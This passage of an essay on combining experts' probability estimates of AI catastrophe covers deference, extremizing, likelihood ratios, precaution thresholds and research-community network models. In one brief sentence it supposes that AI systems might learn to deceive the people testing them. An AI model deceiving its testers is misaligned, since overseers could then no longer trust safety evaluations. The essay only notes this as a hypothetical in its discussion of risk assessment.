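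Suppose ten people have read the same report, which points to a risk of 10%. Each also has separate evidence, which points to 2% on average. Everyone gives equal weight to the report and to their own evidence, so their estimates average 6%. To predict what the others will say, each person gives half the weight to the report's 10% and half to a guess about what the others' separate evidence shows. Each person's best guess is their own estimate, so the predictions average 8%.

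The gap is 2 points, so the corrected figure is 4%. If the report and each person's separate evidence are equally reliable, an analyst who could see all of it would count the report and each of the ten other pieces once, and get 2.7%. The method therefore moves the simple average about 60% of the way to the right answer, and no one has to say what they had read.

The correction works less well when one person has most of the influence. If the ten researchers reason alike, each of the nine will expect the other eight to have started from 26%, deferred to the alarmed researcher, and reported 38%. She will expect everyone else to report 50%. The predictions average 40.4%, so the correction lowers the group's average report from 28.4% to 16.4%, which is still more than twice the average impression.

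The method also depends on how accurately people judge the group's views. The most worried participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated everyone else's worry. If the ten people who had read the report had done the same, and their predictions had averaged 12% instead of 8%, the corrected figure would have been 0%.

*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* suggests that people who barely change their estimates after seeing others' may know more than people who change theirs a lot, and so may deserve more weight. This fits what Becker and colleagues found about factual questions, but on AI risk, people who don't change their estimates could just be stubborn. Among the ten researchers, the method would give more weight to the alarmed one because her estimate didn't change, even though she had never heard what the others thought.

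### Extremizing

A common way to improve an average of probabilities is to *extremize* it, or move it further from the starting probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates the reason with two experts who both start at 1/2 and move to 2/3 after seeing some evidence. If they saw the same evidence, the combined figure should be 2/3. If they saw different evidence, it should be higher than 2/3, because each expert's evidence is a separate reason to raise the probability.

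*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives an example with a coin. The coin's chance of heads is fixed but unknown, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. Two experts each see a different toss land heads, and each concludes that the chance of heads on another toss is 2/3. Someone who had seen both tosses would say 3/4. Any average of the two reports is 2/3, so the analyst has to adjust the average upwards.

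The size of the push depends on how the evidence relates to the event. If the two pieces of evidence were independent once you knew whether the event would happen, the analyst could multiply the odds, 2 × 2, to get odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 4/5. But the two tosses are evidence about the coin, and only indirectly about the next toss, so they overlap a little and justify only 3/4.

Extremizing often works well, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes averaging log-odds and then extremizing as a state-of-the-art method. But the more information people share, the less the analyst should extremize. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing, because members have already used nearly all of each other's information.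 *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) shows that with enough shared information, the right adjustment can even be back towards the starting point.

A simple form of extremizing doubles the average log-odds, which pushes the figure away from 50%. The example of the ten researchers shows how this can go wrong. When nine people at 2% have deferred to one at 50%, doubling moves the log-odds average of their reports from 14.8% to 2.9%, which happens to equal the log-odds average of their impressions. It works because the person they deferred to was at 50%, so deferring by half also halved their log-odds. When nine people at 50% have deferred to one sceptic at 2%, doubling moves the average from 10.5% to 1.4%, although the impressions average 40.4%. In this case the analyst has mistaken the sceptic's influence on the other nine reports for nine people's separate evidence, and amplified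 it.

Another problem with extremizing estimates of AI risk is that people disagree about the starting point. If a group's log-odds average to 5%, the group has moved down if you think people should start at 50%, but up if you think they should start at 1%. Doubling that movement in log-odds gives 0.3% in the first case and 22% in the second. An analyst who can't say where the group started shouldn't extremize its figure.

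### Exchanging evidence instead of conclusions

The writer who gave the bean jar example would prefer that people share what they have learned instead of averaging their conclusions. They could express how strongly their evidence bears on the question as a *likelihood ratio*, the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds.

In one example, a man called Gloomer, who is gloomy by nature, starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime. He then learns of a promising but incomplete technique for making AI safe, and his odds fall to 9 to 1. Gloomer now gives his p(doom) as 90%, which sounds like a reason to worry, even though the evidence he updated on favours survival by 11 to 1.

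A listener who starts at 50% and gives Gloomer's 90% half the weight moves up to 70%, mostly because of his temperament. If she instead applies his evidence to her own odds, they fall from 1 to 1/11, and her credence drops to about 8%.

People can still double-count likelihood ratios, as Robins may have done with his factors for superforecasters and developers. If a second person reports 11 to 1 for the same technique, a listener who multiplies the two ratios gets 121 to 1 from one discovery. She therefore needs to know what the evidence is as well as how strong it is. Even evidence from two different techniques may overlap, because both might fail if AI systems learn to deceive the people testing them.

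The 11 is also Gloomer's judgement. He had to estimate how likely people would be to find such a technique in a world that survives and in one that doesn't, and another researcher who understands the technique equally well might say 2. If the listener can't assess the evidence herself, she is deferring to him about how strong it is. That is still a narrower question than the risk of extinction, and it is easier to check with someone else who knows the technique.

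The method ignores whatever people knew before their latest evidence. This loses no information in Gloomer's case, because his starting odds of 99 to 1 come from his disposition. But another person's starting odds might come from years of studying how governments handled earlier dangerous technologies, and a listener who asks only about recent updates would miss what that person learned. She would also have to ask what the starting odds are based on, and treat the answer as more evidence.

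## Choosing which number to act on

A person deciding alone should normally use their all-things-considered credence, because it draws on everything they know. Their independent impression leaves out the fact that able people disagree with them.

Barnett gives a medical example in *Philosophy Without Belief*. Holly is one of fifty doctors who treat an illness with either drug X or drug Y. Forty-five of them think X works better, while Holly and four others favour Y. In past disputes like this, the larger group has been right nine times out of ten, and Holly has no reason to think she judges drugs better than her colleagues. If she followed her own impression whenever she was in the minority, she would usually give her patients the worse drug. So she should prescribe X, even though Y still looks better to her.

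Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who applies the same rule to economic policy. Sumner reaches his own conclusions and argues for them, but thinks that if someone made him dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy instead.

### A precaution with a 5% threshold

If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* in a catastrophe, it is worth taking on average when the probability of the catastrophe is above *C*/*L*. For a precaution that costs 5 units and would prevent a loss of 100, the threshold is 5%. If the precaution would work only half the time, the threshold is 10%.

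Robins's 2026 figures fall on both sides of 5%. He reported 17.4% after deferring to superforecasters, but would have reported 4.9% if he had given them the same weight and averaged log-odds. The precaution costs 5 units and saves 17.4 units on average at the first figure but 4.9 at the second, so he should take it only if he acts on the first.

Wrongly skipping the precaution is much worse than wrongly taking it. If 17.4% is right, skipping it leaves him 12.4 units worse off on average, but if 4.9% is right, taking it leaves him only 0.1 worse off. He should take the precaution unless he is more than 99% sure that 4.9% is right.

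By the same calculation, the choice between someone's own number and their all-things-considered credence matters only when one would justify a precaution and the other wouldn't. Robins's model output was 42.22% and his all-things-considered credence was 17.4%. Both are above 5%, so he doesn't need to choose between them for this precaution. He would need to choose if the precaution cost 30 units, because only the higher figure would justify it.

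### Betting on extinction

People often test a credence by asking what odds someone would accept, but nobody can collect on an ordinary bet that humanity will go extinct. A sceptic can get around this by paying first, say by giving a pessimist $100 today in return for a larger sum in ten years if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, a pessimist at 17.4% expects to gain by promising anything up to $121, and a sceptic at 4.9% expects to gain by receiving anything above $105.

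In practice, interest affects the repayment more than the disagreement does. At 4% a year, $100 grows to $148 in ten years, which raises the range of acceptable repayments to $156–$179. Someone who just wanted cash now might accept the same terms as a pessimist, so the bet is a poor measure of what either person believes. Asking how much they would pay for a precaution avoids the problem of collecting on a bet.

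The all-things-considered credence is the right one to use for bets that people can collect on. *Six Roles for Inclination* gives a first-person example about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two from someone who has already predicted your choice. The writer finds the case for taking one box more convincing, but would probably bet that taking both is correct, because many of the decision theorists they most respect would take both.

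### Voting in a group

The standard answer needs more care when a group's action depends on several people's choices. In another of Barnett's examples, a team of five votes on the answers to yes-or-no logic problems. Vi is right 90% of the time, the others are each right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. A player who works out "yes" and then sees Vi vote "no" should have a credence of only 25% in "yes". Barnett thinks the player still has a good reason to vote "yes", because the team is right about 93% of the time if everyone votes for their own answer, and 90% of the time if everyone copies Vi.

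*Six Roles for Inclination* explains that a player's vote changes the result only when the other four are split two to two. If Vi is one of the two who disagree with the player, voting for the player's own answer makes it win three to two. If Vi were right 85% of the time, that majority would be right in 61% of these cases.

At exactly 90%, the two sides are equally likely to be right, so a single player who copies Vi does no harm. But if a second player copies her too, her answer always gets three of the five votes, and the team is right only 90% of the time. Voting separately also helps only if people make different mistakes. If Vi fails only on problems that everyone else also gets wrong, the others should copy her.

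### Choosing what to research

Holly also does research but can study only one of the two drugs. Barnett thinks it may make sense for her to study Y while prescribing X.

To see why, suppose each doctor who studies the better drug has a 10% chance of proving that it is better, and studying the worse drug proves nothing. Holly thinks Y has only a 10% chance of being the better drug. On that estimate, the chance that someone finds a proof is 89.5% if all fifty doctors study X, and 93.3% if 45 study X and five study Y. If the other 49 are already studying X, Holly would raise the chance by 0.05 percentage points if she joined them and by a full point if she studied Y.

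So Holly can choose Y without ignoring what her colleagues believe. She can conclude from her all-things-considered credence that somebody should study Y, and she is a good candidate because people often do better work on ideas they find convincing.

The best split would be 35 doctors on X and 15 on Y, which gives a 95.7% chance of a proof. If everyone followed their impressions, only five would study Y.

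Lewis argues for strong deference in belief but also sees a danger in a community that only defers. Nobody would look for new evidence, so the community wouldn't find out when the experts were wrong.

### Zollman's model of transient diversity

In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model of how a research community can settle on the wrong answer too early. Simulated scientists start with random opinions about two methods, one slightly better than the other. In each round, every scientist runs 1,000 trials of the method they think is better, then updates by Bayes' rule on their own results and their neighbours'.

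Groups in which each scientist saw the results of only two neighbours found the better method more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results. In a fully connected group, an unlucky run of results could lead everyone to abandon the better method, and then nobody collected the data needed to correct the mistake.

Fully connected groups also did better when their scientists were stubborn. But when scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, many groups still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs *transient diversity*, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends.

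Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, using a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly, and reported no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, which set the field back about thirty years. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that the idea was right.

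The simulated scientists share data rather than conclusions, so they never defer. People who all act on independent impressions can therefore still settle on an answer too early if they have all seen the same misleading evidence. Deference makes this more likely because it leads people to agree even when they read the evidence differently.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model with other settings and found that sharing less information rarely helps. Zollman had set the methods' success rates a tenth of a percentage point apart. With ten scientists, the benefit of sharing less fell below two percentage points when the methods differed by one point, and vanished when they differed by 2.5. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original difference, fully connected groups succeeded 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average,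 while sparsely connected groups always succeeded but took 1,977.

Sharing less therefore helps only on hard problems, where there are few researchers, little data and options that are difficult to tell apart. Research on preventing an AI catastrophe may be like this, but Rosenstock and colleagues caution that nobody knows which real communities match which model. They found that all the models they discussed supported the need for transient diversity, a period in which researchers test different options before settling on one. To maintain that diversity, they would rather share data freely and rely on people who keep testing options that look worse. This supports letting some researchers follow their impressions without withholding data from anyone.

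### The independence thesis

In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) asked whether a good method for one scientist is also good for a group. The thesis is that rational individuals can form irrational groups and irrational individuals can form rational ones. In their model, scientists in a network repeatedly choose among actions, such as different experiments, and see their own and their neighbours' results. A method succeeds if the chance that its user picks one of the best actions approaches 1 over time.

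Some methods provably succeed for a lone scientist but fail in a group. One such method is to try unpromising options less often the more neighbours one has. A scientist working alone explores enough to find the best option, but when everyone in a group cuts back, they can all get stuck on a poor one.

They also proved the reverse. Suppose each scientist has a favourite option, tries it with probability 1/*n* in round *n*, and otherwise does whatever has worked best so far. A lone scientist can get stuck because she may never try an option that is better than both her favourite and the one that has worked best so far. But if every option is somebody's favourite, each gets tested enough, and news of the best one spreads through the network. The scientists don't need to be very stubborn, since on average each makes about seven special attempts at a favourite in the first 1,000 rounds and about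 14 in the first million.

These results concern the long run, so they don't show that a group will find the best option before a deadline. The thesis also fails in one direction under a stricter standard, which requires each member's method to succeed whatever the neighbours do. If every member meets that standard, the group succeeds too.

Critics might object that real networks change and that information often flows only one way. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues reply that any more complex model would still contain the methods they describe, so it would also contain the same conflict between individual and group success. Their reply is a good reason to think the conflict is possible, but not to think it is common.

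In *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, Rich and Liu (2024) are sceptical of claims that a real group is rational although its members aren't. They suggest that information cascades, a standard example, are better understood in terms of cooperation. Holly's case fits this suggestion. She knows Y is probably the worse drug but has a good reason to study it anyway, so she isn't irrational to do so.

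### Working on a view without believing it

Barnett thinks philosophers can sincerely defend views that they don't believe. To do so, they need a *disagreement-insulated inclination*, which is close to an independent impression. Suppose Pat finds the arguments for physicalism (the view that everything is physical) convincing, but most philosophers then come to favour dualism, which treats the mind as something more. Pat should bet on dualism, but she can go on defending physicalism because it still seems right to her.

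Barnett also proposes that people set aside disagreement they expect but haven't yet encountered. If a researcher expects half her colleagues to reject her new argument, her all-things-considered credence should fall before she shows the argument to anyone, but her inclination needn't. She should still correct her inclination for biases she knows she has, such as a weakness for elegant theories, because this makes her more accurate without pushing everyone towards the same view.

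Will Fleisher's account is based on commitment instead. *Six Roles for Inclination* summarises *endorsing* a view as, roughly, committing to act as if it were true, for the good of a shared enterprise. People can choose to make such a commitment even though they can't choose what seems right to them. In the drug example, the best split needs ten more doctors working on Y than favour it, so ten of the doctors who find X more convincing could endorse Y for the purposes of research.

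Lewis suspects that most people can't spend a career on an idea they expect to fail, and that people who do groundbreaking research may have to be overconfident. Better-calibrated colleagues could then judge how likely their ideas are to be right.

Readers also face a risk, because a researcher who wants attention has a reason to defend whichever view is most striking. Basu (2024), in *Against Publishing Without Belief*, compares academics with journalists and argues that the pressure to publish distorts the work of both. Publishing an all-things-considered credence beside the independent impression would warn readers, though it wouldn't remove the incentive to defend striking views.

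Working on an unlikely idea is reasonable when other people can catch the mistakes before they do much harm. A company that releases a potentially dangerous AI system because its own researchers feel optimistic is in the same position as Holly when she prescribes, so it should take account of everyone who disagrees.

### Who needs an impression

Aird uses all-things-considered beliefs to guide career and research decisions. A commenter on Aird's post about independent impressions argued for using impressions instead, saying that people understand their own impressions in more detail and find them more motivating. The commenter added that if everyone acted on their impressions, the community's work would roughly reflect all its members' combined views.

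Aird accepted the first two points but thought the last one overlooked differences in skill. Suppose Alice thinks problem X matters most and Bob thinks problem Y does. They trust each other's judgement, and Alice is much better suited to working on Y. It may then be best, in both their views, for Alice to work on Y and Bob to work on X.

Aird also thought it would be inefficient for everyone to form a well-informed impression of every question relevant to their career. Some people can specialise in comparing the world's problems, while others learn how American politics works. A specialist in legislation can borrow someone else's probability of an AI catastrophe, but shouldn't then report it in a survey as an independent impression.

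Aird suggested that a community could spread its efforts across several possibilities to allow for uncertainty. The commenter replied that people would also need to know what everyone else was working on. Holly's choice of drug depends on this too, since studying Y would add much less if fifteen others were already studying it.

### Advice to an official

An official who receives figures from many experts should ask for their independent impressions and their reasons, then make one person responsible for the final estimate.

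Suppose two equally good advisers have impressions of 12% and 2%, and an official will take a precaution if the risk is above 5%. The advisers talk before they report. The first moves halfway toward the second, to 7%, and the second doesn't move. The official averages 7% and 2%, gets 4.5%, and does nothing. If the advisers had reported their impressions, or if the second had been as modest as the first, the average would have been 7% and the official would have acted.

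Barnett's example of Gavin shows why the adviser and the official should use different numbers. Gavin thinks a policy would do good, but most of his fellow experts think it would do harm, and he has usually been wrong when in the minority. If he sits on a committee assessing the policy, he should argue for it, so that the others can either find his mistake or discover that he is right. If he is the governor and has to decide alone, he should veto it.

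The official can use the experts' reasons to see when two of them rely on the same study, or when one is estimating the chance of a different event. The reasons also help the official choose whom to ask. *Value of independence between experts* argues that no purely formal proof can show that more autonomous experts are more reliable. Their value comes from the range of critical viewpoints they cover, which is another reason to consult different kinds of expert.

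One person should make the final estimate because otherwise several people may correct for the same disagreement. An adviser might lower a figure because others are less worried, the committee's chair might lower it again for the same reason, and the official might do so a third time. The person responsible for the estimate should record whose views they used and how much weight they gave each. They should also settle on the estimate before looking at what the precaution costs, so that the cost doesn't influence the estimate.
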